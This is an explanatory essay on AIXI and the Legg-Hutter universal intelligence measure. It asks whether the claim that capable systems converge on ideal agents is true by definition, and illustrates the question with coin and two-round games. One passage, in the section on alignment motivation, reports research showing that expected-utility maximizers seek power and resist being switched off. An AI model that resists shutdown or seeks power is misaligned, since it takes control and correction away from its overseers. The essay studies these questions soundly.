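# Defining intelligence as closeness to an ideal agent, and whether that makes convergence claims circular

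## Ideal agents and the claim that capable systems come to resemble them

In AI theory, an ideal agent is a decision-maker that by construction gets the highest possible expected reward or utility, given a stated weighting of the situations it might face. The best-known example is AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. No computer can carry out the calculation that defines AIXI, but the definition is compact enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about it. Hutter also helped devise a scale of machine intelligence on which AIXI scores highest, so he suggested in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that one could call AIXI the most intelligent agent.

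Some writers on AI expect systems to become more like ideal agents as they become more capable. This convergence claim may be a forecast about machines, or it may simply follow from how its author uses the word "capable", in which case no machine could contradict it.

### A game with two coins

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the basic vocabulary with a coin game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle a player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise, and the game repeats. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. Each guess is an action, after which the player receives an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward (a dollar or nothing).

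The player's policy is the rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. "Always guess one" is a policy, and so is "keep count of the heads and switch if the coins look biased". Legg and Hutter treat the agent as simply its policy, a function π that gives a probability to every possible next action after every possible history. They leave open how the agent works inside, so it could be an algorithm or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

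With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. Guessing "one" therefore has an expected reward of 50 cents a round, and either other guess has an expected reward of 25 cents. If each coin instead lands heads with probability 0.8, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head 32%, so the best guess is "two". A player who keeps guessing "one" then earns on average 32 cents a round less than the best policy would, and this difference is called the player's regret.

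When a player does not know which coins are on the table, the best guess depends on how likely each kind of table is, so the definition of an ideal agent needs a weighting over the possible tables. If half of all tables have fair coins and half have the 0.8 coins, an opening guess of "two" earns 44.5 cents on average and "one" earns 41, so the ideal player opens with "two". If no heads then show, the probability of a fair table rises to 86%, because that result is much more likely with fair coins, and the ideal player switches to "one". If nine tables in ten were fair, the ideal player would open with "one". A player can therefore be ideal under one weighting and perform poorly under another.

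Utility is a broader notion than reward. It is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and it need not rise in step with money: someone who is a dollar short of the bus fare may care a great deal about the first dollar and little about the second. An expected utility maximizer chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. The mathematician Lionel Levine gives the formula for whole policies. In the notation of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, the agent picks

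π* ∈ arg max_π E_{τ∼Q_π}[u(τ)],

where τ is a complete course of events, u(τ) is its utility, and Q_π gives the probability of each course of events if the agent follows π. Those probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. Levine's example is a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. It can plan flawlessly and still set the pizza down in traffic.

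Coherence, finally, means choosing as if by one consistent set of preferences and beliefs. Suppose the player holds a slip with a guess printed on it, and prefers "one" to "none", "two" to "one", and "none" to "two". No set of utilities can rank the slips that way, and a dealer could charge the player a cent for each swap until the player held the first slip again. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, one of which rules out such circles, then some utility function ranks all the gambles by expected utility exactly as the agent does. The agent need not calculate expected utilities for this to hold.

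### Resemblance in score, in behavior and in structure

A system can resemble an ideal agent in the reward it gets, its behavior or its internal workings. Each kind of resemblance leads to a different claim about convergence, and people who argue about convergence do not always say which claim they mean.

In the score version, capable systems get nearly as much reward as the ideal agent would. This is the natural reading when the ideal is the endpoint of a scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in Universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, and uses that endpoint to give its discussion of superintelligence some formal grounding. Hutter similarly regards existing approaches to AI as approximations of the ideal. But two agents can expect the same reward and still act differently.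 For example, if players win a prize for guessing how many heads two coins will show, and each coin lands heads two times in three, then one head and two heads each have a 4/9 chance. A player who always guesses "one" and a player who always guesses "two" have the same expected winnings but never make the same guess.

The behavior version of the claim is about choices. Arbital's wiki article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* states it carefully. It argues that strong and general optimization should remove any wasteful pattern of behavior for which a better alternative is easy to find. Perfect coherence requires too much computation for any real system, so the article concludes only that humans will not be able to predict any specific large violation of coherence by a sufficiently optimized agent. Levine suggests that competition may select for agents that are well modeled as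 maximizers even if nobody designed them that way. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) more cautiously describes a pressure toward coherence on anything that has preferences, which may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

These claims are about coherence, which requires less than acting like a particular ideal agent. A player who wants to lose, and so guesses "none" every round at the table with the 0.8 coins, may be perfectly coherent. That player maximizes an odd utility function while earning 4 cents a round, compared with the ideal player's 64. So "more like an ideal agent" can mean more like the agent that maximizes the reward we have chosen, or more like an agent that maximizes some utility function, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

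In the structure version, a capable system contains the explicit beliefs, goals and planning that appear in the ideal's description. Levine's utility maximizer, for example, holds a model of the world, updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence), and selects a policy by expected utility. A system can match the ideal's behavior without any of these parts. For a game of ten rounds, a list of 29,524 lines could give the ideal player's guess for every possible run of results, and a player who looked up each guess would act exactly like the ideal one without having any beliefs about the coins. Having the parts does not guarantee ideal behavior either, since the pizza drone has beliefs, a goal and a plan but does its job badly.

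### Why people want the claim to be true, or false

The convergence claim gives a reason to study AIXI even though it describes current systems poorly, since it might describe later ones well. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses this reasoning explicitly. It argues that although people could not yet build systems more intelligent than humans, they could analyze a mathematically defined rational agent and learn from it how such systems might do harm. The analysis applies to real machines only if they turn out to resemble that agent.

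Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has traditionally assumed that advanced systems will act as if they maximize expected utility, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Many researchers have therefore framed their task as aligning a maximizer. Researchers have shown that, for a wide range of utility functions with no time limit, a maximizer seeks power over its environment and resists being turned off if it knows that it has an off switch. If every sufficiently capable system must become a maximizer, safety researchers have to deal with those results. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* traces that conclusion to two premises, that rationality requires an agent to maximize expected utility and that intelligence implies rationality. It disputes the first, and adds that limits on computation could keep even a very advanced system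 from maximizing expected utility. If capable systems need not become maximizers, engineers have other options, such as tools that choose consistently within one task and have no preferences across tasks.

The forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* draws a harsher conclusion. It argues that neither humans nor other animals are strongly coherent, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce systems that are. It predicts that most safety research on strongly coherent agents will prove useless for powerful systems, because those systems will be of a different type. This prediction is contestable.

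How much of the theory of ideal agents applies to capable systems depends on the way in which those systems are claimed to resemble ideal agents. A theorem about what maximizers choose applies if a system behaves like a maximizer of the kind of utility function that the theorem covers. A safety method that inspects or edits an agent's goals requires resemblance in structure. Resemblance in score supports much less. We then know that a system does well on whatever the score counts, but not how it would act in situations that add little to the score, which are often the ones that safety researchers worry about.

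### Describing a counterexample

A claim is true by definition when the meanings of its words guarantee it, so that no possible system could be a counterexample. It is substantive when we can describe a system or observation that would refute it. We can tell which kind a claim is by trying to describe such a system, which only has to be free of contradiction, even if it is unlikely or doesn't exist.

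The sentence "No player has higher expected winnings, averaged over the tables, than the ideal player" is true by definition, because the ideal player is defined as the policy that earns the most on average over those tables, with the same weights. A stubborn player who always guesses "one" is not a counterexample. At a fair table, that player's first guess is worth 50 cents and the ideal player's opening "two" only 25, but the stubborn player loses this advantage at the other tables.

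The claim "Players who win more at the coin game have fewer circular preferences" could be false without contradiction. A player could track the bias of the coins perfectly and win more than anyone else in the room, yet between rounds pay a cent to move from the window seat to the door seat, another to move from the door to the bar, and a third to move from the bar back to the window. Only observation can settle whether winners tend to be like this player, and it may contradict the claim. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) compared animals, people, organizations and machine learning models, and the results suggested that entities become less coherent as they become smarter.

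A sentence that is true by definition can be useful, for instance in defining a scale, but it cannot support a forecast, because it would be true no matter what systems people built.

The test works only if the terms keep the same meaning throughout. AI Impacts points out that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above all others. For example, the player who keeps changing seats may value sitting at the window at nine, by the door at ten and at the bar at eleven, and may consider that sequence worth the three cents. Accepting that explanation makes the claim about winners impossible to refute, and therefore empty.

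A forum post on what it could mean to become "more like a utility maximizer" considers several definitions that might allow counterexamples. One could count how many of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions an agent satisfies, but there are only four, so the count allows hardly any differences of degree. One could also count the money an agent wastes, but if any utility function is allowed, waste can always be redescribed as spending on something the agent wanted. The author prefers to require preferences that stay the same over time and under small disturbances. This makes counterexamples possible, but it also counts against some sensible behavior, since, as a commenter observes, it is sensible for people to want food at some hours and not at others. Any such restriction is a substantive assumption about what agents care about, and a convergence claim that relies on one needs an argument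 for it.

Whether the claim that capable systems converge on the ideal is circular depends on what "capable" means, as well as on which resemblance is being asserted. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, gsastry, guessed that the intuition behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theoretical work was that "advanced agents, since they are advanced, will act closer to ideal agents". If an advanced agent is by definition one that stands high on a scale with the ideal at the top, then the score version is true by definition, but whether the agent also acts or works like the ideal remains open. If "advanced" means heavily optimized, as in the Arbital article, there could be powerful systems to which the claim does not apply, such as the article's example of a fixed set of algorithms run on enormous computing power. If it means success at tasks, measured for example by how long a skilled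 human would need for them, then all three versions are substantive and each needs its own evidence.

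## The universal intelligence measure and its highest scorer

Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg set out the universal intelligence measure, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), in full in 2007. They start from what psychologists mean by intelligence and derive a formula without using AIXI, which they introduce only afterwards, as the agent with the highest score. But Hutter had developed AIXI first, and the measure grew out of it.

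### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence, among them W. V. Bingham's ability to solve new problems and R. J. Sternberg's skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your life. The definitions share the idea of an individual who interacts with something external, succeeds to some degree at a goal, and has to learn because it cannot know in advance what it will encounter. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into one sentence, which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition describes the effect of mental abilities without listing any. Reasoning and planning contribute to an agent's intelligence only if they help it achieve its goals, and an agent that achieved the same goals using abilities humans lack would be just as intelligent.

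To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell an agent its goal. A rat or a simple program can't understand a task explained in words, so Legg and Hutter used rewards, as animal trainers do. Each reward is a number between 0 and 1, and every agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The rules of the environment determine what earns a reward, so pursuing that goal can mean doing almost anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. The finished formula therefore has no separate symbol for goals.

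Legg and Hutter admit that having the environment supply rewards is a simplification. A reward is really an interpretation of the state of the physical world, like the pain of touching something hot. A more accurate model would put a separate goal system between the agent and the world. They include that system in the environment so that the agent has no direct control over it, since an agent that set its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever.

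The next problem is how to compare agents that earn their rewards at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 steps the explorer leads by about 936 to 900. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, usually settle such comparisons by discounting, which multiplies a reward *i* steps ahead by γ^i, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth 0.42 ten steps ahead and about 0.004 a hundred steps ahead, so an agent has little reason to plan beyond about 20 steps. Whatever value of γ we choose, some tasks require planning further ahead than the discounting gives an agent reason to.

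Legg and Hutter did not want an arbitrary number of this kind inside a definition of intelligence. They admit only environments whose total reward, over all time, can never exceed 1. Each environment then settles for itself how much early and late rewards matter, and the success of a policy π in an environment μ is its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1.

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities some program could calculate. These can include chance events such as coin tosses, because a program can state the odds of a toss even though it can't predict the result. Without the restriction, some environments would have no finite description, and nobody could test an agent in them on a computer. Legg and Hutter think the restriction is minor, since no known law of physics violates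 it.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. We mark 58 as wrong only because the rule behind it is much more complicated.

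The standard measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas most irregular strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. An environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment whose shortest description has 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits gets about one millionth. K depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs, so the weights do too.

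Putting the parts together gives the measure:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

We multiply the policy's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight, then add up the results. The weight depends on how hard the environment is to describe, not on how hard it is to do well in. For example, an extremely intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is as easy as possible, but it still has a tiny weight. A specialist scores badly on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment is only one small term in the sum, and Deep Blue would earn little in the others.

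### AIXI and the order relation

Hutter developed AIXI from the late 1990s on to answer how an agent should act if it knows only that its environment is computable. Hutter (2007) derives it in two steps in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He first supposes that the agent does know the probabilities μ that govern its environment. The agent can then calculate the best policy by going through every possible future, averaging over what the environment might do, and picking the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter calls this agent's optimality "obvious by construction".

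A real agent does not know μ. So in the second step Hutter replaces it with a mixture of all computable environments, written ξ, in which simpler environments have more weight. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s had used such a mixture to predict sequences. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, describes AIXI as "essentially the same trick" applied to an agent that acts, and gives the environments in the mixture the weights 2^(−K(μ)). For an agent that lives for m steps, AIXI's action at step k is

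a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) ξ(e₁…e_m | a₁…a_m),

where e stands for what the agent receives at a step, an observation together with a reward. The right-hand end of the formula multiplies the total reward of one possible future by the probability that the mixture gives to it. Each sum averages over what the environment might do at that step, and each maximum reflects that the agent will make its best choice when the time comes. The formula needs no separate rule for learning. As the history grows, environments that made it improbable lose influence on the mixture's predictions, exactly as Bayes's rule requires.

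AIXI is uncomputable because K is, and even with K in hand nobody could carry out the averaging over all futures.

In the same work, Hutter defines an intelligence order relation. One policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected future reward in the mixture ξ is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI ranks highest because it maximizes this expected reward. Hutter firmly believed that the relation captures the intuitive meaning of intelligence. He did not prove the relation reliable, but he noted that such a proof would also prove AIXI universally optimal.

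According to the 2007 paper, the measure Υ derives from this order relation, which Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. Legg writes in the preface to his thesis that if AIXI really is an optimally intelligent machine, one may be able to "turn the problem around" and use the theory behind it to define intelligence.

### Why no policy can score higher

A short proof shows that AIXI has the highest Υ if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Since ξ is a weighted sum of environments, a policy's expected reward in ξ is the same weighted sum of its expected rewards in those environments. Legg and Hutter (2006) therefore write Υ(π) = V(π, ξ) in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the short first version of the paper. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest V(π, ξ).

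This argument doesn't depend on how AIXI behaves or what the environments are like, and specialists in the theory acknowledge this. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) write in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that AIXI achieves the highest score "per definition". The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the result "not surprising", because the measure is the value of a policy in the mixture.

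A game small enough to work out by hand shows the same thing. It has two rounds, and in each the player chooses L or R. A correct choice earns a reward of 0.5 and a wrong one earns nothing, so the total is at most 1. The player faces one of three environments and sees only the rewards. In E1, which has weight 1/2, L is always correct. In E2, which has weight 1/4, R is always correct. In E3, which has weight 1/8, R is correct in the first round and L in the second. The weights are toy stand-ins for 2^(−K), and nobody has computed the real ones. The table gives the expected total reward of five policies in each environment, and each policy's weighted sum.

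| Policy | E1 (1/2) | E2 (1/4) | E3 (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L first, repeat if it pays, else switch | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |
| R first, repeat if it pays, else switch | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Always L | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Flip a coin each round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Always R | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |

We can find the ideal policy as AIXI would, by reasoning backward from the second round. Suppose the player opens with L. If L is rewarded, the environment must be E1, and the player should choose L again. If L is not rewarded, only E2 and E3 remain. E2 has twice the weight of E3, so R has a two-in-three chance of being rewarded next, and the player should switch. This plan collects the full reward in E1 and half of it in E2, for a score of 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.625. The best plan that opens with R scores only 0.5625. The ideal player therefore opens with L,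 and no policy can score above 0.625.

We can also combine the three environments into one. Suppose a dealer shuffles eight cards, four marked E1, two marked E2, one marked E3 and one blank. The dealer secretly draws one and runs the game it names, or pays nothing if the card is blank. A player's expected winnings are exactly the score in the table. The dealer corresponds to the mixture ξ, and as with the coin tables, the ideal player scores highest by definition.

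The ideal player earns nothing in E3, where each of the other four policies can expect 0.5. Legg and Hutter give a similar example in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots any player who says it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it had the best prospects given what the player could know. Υ measures performance across all environments, so a player can score highly despite doing badly in some of them.

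The game also shows how Υ differs from the order relation. Always choosing L scores 0.5625 on Υ, and always choosing R scores 0.3125. The order relation does not rank the two policies, because it compares them after every history. Always choosing L has better prospects at the start, but if L gives no reward in the first round, always choosing R has better prospects from then on.

No policy can be best in every environment, which would be a stronger ideal than being best on average. Hutter's example is an agent facing two unmarked doors. One leads to a heaven of endless reward and the other to a hell with none, and the agent cannot go back. Whichever door a policy picks, it fails in the environment where that door leads to hell. Hutter therefore proved that AIXI has a weaker property, Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and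 better in at least one.

Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other agents, because Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments count. In the game above, opening with R and switching when it fails earns at least as much as always choosing R in all three environments, so always choosing R looks inferior. In a fourth environment that rewards L first and then R, however, always choosing R earns 0.5 and the switching policy earns nothing. However foolish a policy is, some computable environment rewards it for a choice that a rival would make differently. AIXI's advantage across the whole range of environments therefore lies in its weighted average reward, which Υ measures.

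More informative theorems exist for narrower classes of environments. Legg reports Hutter's result that if some agent can learn, in every environment of a class, to do as well in the long run as an agent that knew the environment from the start, then an agent built like AIXI for that class will learn to do so too. This result is about learning and does not follow from how intelligence is scored. It does not extend to all computable environments, because the two-door example shows that no agent can meet this standard in every one of them.

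### The case for the measure

AIXI ranks first by construction, so its rank cannot show that Υ measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter's main argument for the measure is its derivation. They took a mainstream informal definition of intelligence and made it exact one piece at a time, so anyone who accepts the definition and the steps should accept the result. The steps are fairly uncontroversial within reinforcement learning. One of the most common complaints Legg and Hutter heard was that everybody already knew this, and they concede that the equation follows fairly straightforwardly for anyone who accepts the reinforcement learning framework and adds Occam's razor and some complexity theory.

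The starting definition is easier to dispute. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in holding that such a definition cannot be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for science. He compares six candidates, including reward optimization and adaptation to an environment, and prefers one that combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. On Carnap's view, Υ must be justified by its usefulness, and a rival definition with a different top scorer would not contradict it.

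A second argument is that Υ ranks simple agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter start with an agent that acts at random. The next agent keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and takes that action 90% of the time. This second agent should beat the random one in nearly every environment with any structure. It should also beat Deep Blue, which cannot exploit even trivial regularities outside chess. But it cannot learn to alternate between two actions, because it does not take its last action into account. An agent that remembers the last two steps can, so it scores higher still.

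That agent fails at an imaginary playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small immediate reward, while climbing gives nothing until the agent slides down and receives a much larger one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting, so an agent that looks two steps ahead will climb. Each improvement raises Υ in general, as most people would expect of improvements in intelligence. This supports the formula, because the ordering could have come out wrong, but the evidence comes from the bottom of the scale, where agents are simple enough to analyze by hand. Legg and Hutter do not know how a human would score, but suggest that we might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialized for human senses.

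They also argue that a machine with a high Υ would be powerful and useful whether or not we call it intelligent. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a related reason to value the measure, which is that it tracks what matters for control. According to the review, if two agents with very different scores have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the one with the higher score will win in most cases. This is an empirical claim, and the outcome of a contest between two such agents could count against it.

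Finally, Legg and Hutter support the measure by citing its connection with AIXI, which links high scores to AIXI's proven optimality. This argument is weaker than the others because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from AIXI. The agreement between Υ and AIXI will reassure anyone who already regards AIXI as the ideal of intelligence, but it is not evidence that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. Support for the measure has to come from the psychologists' definitions and the ordering of simple agents, which are independent of AIXI.

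### A version that computers can run

Like AIXI, Υ is uncomputable. It also doesn't account for the resources an agent uses. As Schaul and his colleagues point out, two agents that act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose its actions. Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical substitute, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

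Legg and Veness's central idea is to sample programs at random, which avoids computing K. If we choose each bit at random, a particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs appear more often, in the proportion required by Occam's razor. They ran each sampled program as an environment, let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of steps, and averaged the rewards. They did not need to weight the average, because the sampling already favors short programs in the right proportion.

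The test used BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as its reference machine, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol so that environments could involve chance. It excluded any program that ran for more than 1,000 computation steps in one interaction cycle, which removed programs that never stop. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

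Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs per test. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations. Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much each action is worth in each situation, and HLQ(λ) is a variant that adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of its environment and planning with a sample of simulated futures. It needed so much computation that they tested it on fewer programs than the other agents.

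In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order the authors had expected, from lowest to highest: Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI. The results stayed much the same when the authors varied details of the reference machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape, though they tried no other language. They concluded that the test behaved sensibly, but granted that no experiment can show a test of intelligence to be correct. Their evidence for the test was that the agents they already thought more intelligent scored higher, so the ranking is not independent evidence that those agents, including MC-AIXI, are more intelligent.

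Still, MC-AIXI's first place, unlike AIXI's, was an experimental finding, because MC-AIXI is a program with a limited model and a limited search, and no definition guarantees its rank. In shorter runs all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead while the others kept their order. Its elaborate model of the world seems to take longer to learn, and the first attempts to modify MC-AIXI to score as well in short runs failed. In runs of 50,000 steps, more planning consistently raised its score, but giving its model a longer stretch of history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

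## What the measure makes true by definition, and what it leaves open

If "more capable" means "higher Υ", a system that becomes more capable must get closer to AIXI's score, but it need not act more like AIXI or work internally more like the AIXI formula. The two-round game, in which a player chooses L or R in one of three environments, is small enough to show this with exact numbers.

### Closeness in score

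A policy's regret, averaged over the weighted environments, is AIXI's Υ minus the policy's Υ. AIXI's Υ is fixed, and Legg and Hutter define it as the upper bound of the scale, so any rise in a policy's Υ reduces its regret by the same amount. In the game, the highest possible score is 0.625. A player who switches from flipping a coin (0.4375) to always choosing L (0.5625) reduces their regret from 0.1875 to 0.0625. This follows from the definition of regret, so no observation of the player could refute it.

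On any scale with a maximum, a higher score is closer to that maximum. A student whose mark rises from 60 to 80 out of 100 has come closer to a perfect mark, whether the subject was algebra or handwriting. Likewise, an agent whose Υ score rose would come closer to the maximum even if Υ measured something of no interest.

The definition also does not imply that anyone will build systems with a higher Υ. Genewein and colleagues treat further progress as an open question. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If capabilities grew in proportion to effective compute, progress would be exponential, but with strongly diminishing returns it would be only linear. A forecast that the systems of 2030 will have a higher Υ than today's could turn out to be false, even though any system with a higher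 Υ is by definition closer to AIXI in score.

### Closeness in behavior

The player who opens with R, then repeats a choice that was rewarded and switches from one that wasn't, scores 0.5625. That is only 0.0625 below the maximum, yet this player always opens with the opposite move from the top scorer and does better in two of the three environments. In E2, where R is always rewarded, it earns 1 and the top scorer earns 0.5. In E3, where R is rewarded first and then L, it earns 0.5 and the top scorer earns 0. After weighting, these two gains total 0.1875. In E1, where L is always rewarded, the player earns 0.5 less than the top scorer, which lowers its score by 0.25 because E1 has a weight of 1/2. The score shows only the net loss of 0.0625.

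*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a good deal of knowledge about it. Google's driving software, for example, would drive better than AIXI on AIXI's first time in a car, although it would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving. Comparing the two on Υ would therefore be of little use to a passenger choosing between them.

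A small gap in score does limit how a policy can depart from the ideal player. Each departure must either be unlikely or lose little expected reward. This is because the policy's regret is a sum over its departures, where each term is the probability of reaching that choice multiplied by the reward that the ideal player would expect to lose by departing there.

The R-first learner loses the whole 0.0625 on its first move and plays perfectly afterwards. The player who always chooses L starts correctly but makes a mistake by choosing L again after it gives no reward. This happens in E2 and E3, which have a combined weight of 3/8, and the mistake loses 1/6 on average, so the total loss is again 3/8 × 1/6 = 0.0625. The two players are therefore equally far from the maximum, although they never make the same choice in E2 and E3.

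AIXI's own weights and the rewards determine which situations count as unlikely and which mistakes lower the score only slightly. An agent can therefore have an excellent score and still behave in any way in situations that carry little weight. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, notes that for any reference machine, all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score comes from a finite number of environments. The agent's behavior in the infinitely many others has almost no effect on its score.

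An agent has the same freedom at later time steps. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that copies AIXI for the first *k* steps and then repeats one arbitrary action forever. Their version of Υ discounts later rewards, so a large enough *k* brings this policy's score as close to AIXI's as we like. If each step counts 5% less than the one before, copying 90 steps brings the score within 0.01 of the maximum, even though the policy ignores everything that happens afterward.

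### Closeness in structure

The player who always chooses L scores 0.5625, the same as the R-first learner. The R-first learner uses the first reward to work out which environments are still possible. The player who always chooses L ignores the rewards and learns nothing, but does well because L is always correct in E1, which has more than half of the total weight.

Alexander (2019) proves in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that, in any single environment without chance events, every agent has an equal that ignores all its observations and rewards. This second agent replays a recording of the first agent's actions. Alexander concludes that no single environment can serve as a measure of intelligence. Υ is less vulnerable because it averages over many environments, and a recording that succeeds in one will usually fail in others. But Alexander also objects that an agent's Υ depends almost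 entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

As with the list of guesses for the coin game, a policy can match the top scorer without any reasoning. A player who reads each move from a three-line card scores 0.625 without ever weighing E2 against E3. Leike and Hutter's policy that copies AIXI works the same way, because a finite table can store AIXI's first *k* actions. If the agent can receive only two different signals at each step, a table for 90 steps needs about 10²⁷ lines. Nobody could build such a table or work out what to write in it. But although AIXI is uncomputable, an ordinary program could read the table, and it would come within 0.01 of the maximum without calculating a probability or comparing two plans.

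The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's) by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and argued that it has no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it solves a huge range of problems. This is consistent with defining intelligence by what a system achieves, but it also means they cannot tell from a high Υ alone whether a system has explicit beliefs, goals or plans.

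It is plausible that no physical computer could hold 10²⁷ lines, and that any real machine with a very high Υ would therefore have to compress the table, perhaps into something like a model of the world. But this conclusion depends on memory limits, which the definition of Υ leaves out. Theorems that infer inner structure from performance also require additional conditions.

### Skill at other goals

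A player of the two-round game might want to earn as little as possible, perhaps because the winnings go to a rival. This player opens with R, which is less likely to pay than L. If R doesn't pay, the environment must be E1, and the player chooses R again. If R does pay, the environment is either E2 or E3. E2 is twice as likely, so the player switches to L. The player earns nothing in E1, 0.5 in E2 and 1 in E3, where L also pays. The score is 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.25, the lowest any policy can get.

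The reward avoider reasons as well as the ideal player. If the dealer paid 0.5 for every wrong choice instead of every right one, the same policy would score 0.625, the highest possible score under those rules. Under the original rules, a player who flips a coin and pursues no goal scores 0.4375, well above the reward avoider. This is a counterexample to the claim that systems with a higher Υ are more like maximizers of some utility function.

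The full measure has the same property. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI has a "twin sister", which minimizes expected reward and has the lowest possible Υ. Scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns a minimizer into a maximizer. Legg and Hutter had already made an exception for such agents by calling the random agent the least intelligent only among agents that are not trying to do badly.

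*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the measure to rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can punish agents as well as reward them. It pairs each agent with a "dual" that treats punishments as rewards and rewards as punishments. If the reference machine gives every environment the same weight as the version with all reward signs reversed, the dual's score is the negative of the original agent's.

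Alexander and Hutter then consider ignoring the minus sign, which would give both agents equal credit, because a person who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false IQ test must know the answers. They do not choose between the two versions. They regard the version with the sign as a measure of performance and the version without it as a measure of the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction.

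Ignoring the sign helps only agents whose goal is the exact opposite of reward. Alexander and Hutter also prove that, on such a reference machine, any agent whose actions do not depend on its rewards scores exactly zero. An agent that cares only about turning every screen it sees blue, and never takes its rewards into account, gets the same score as an agent that repeats one action forever, however ingeniously it pursues that goal.

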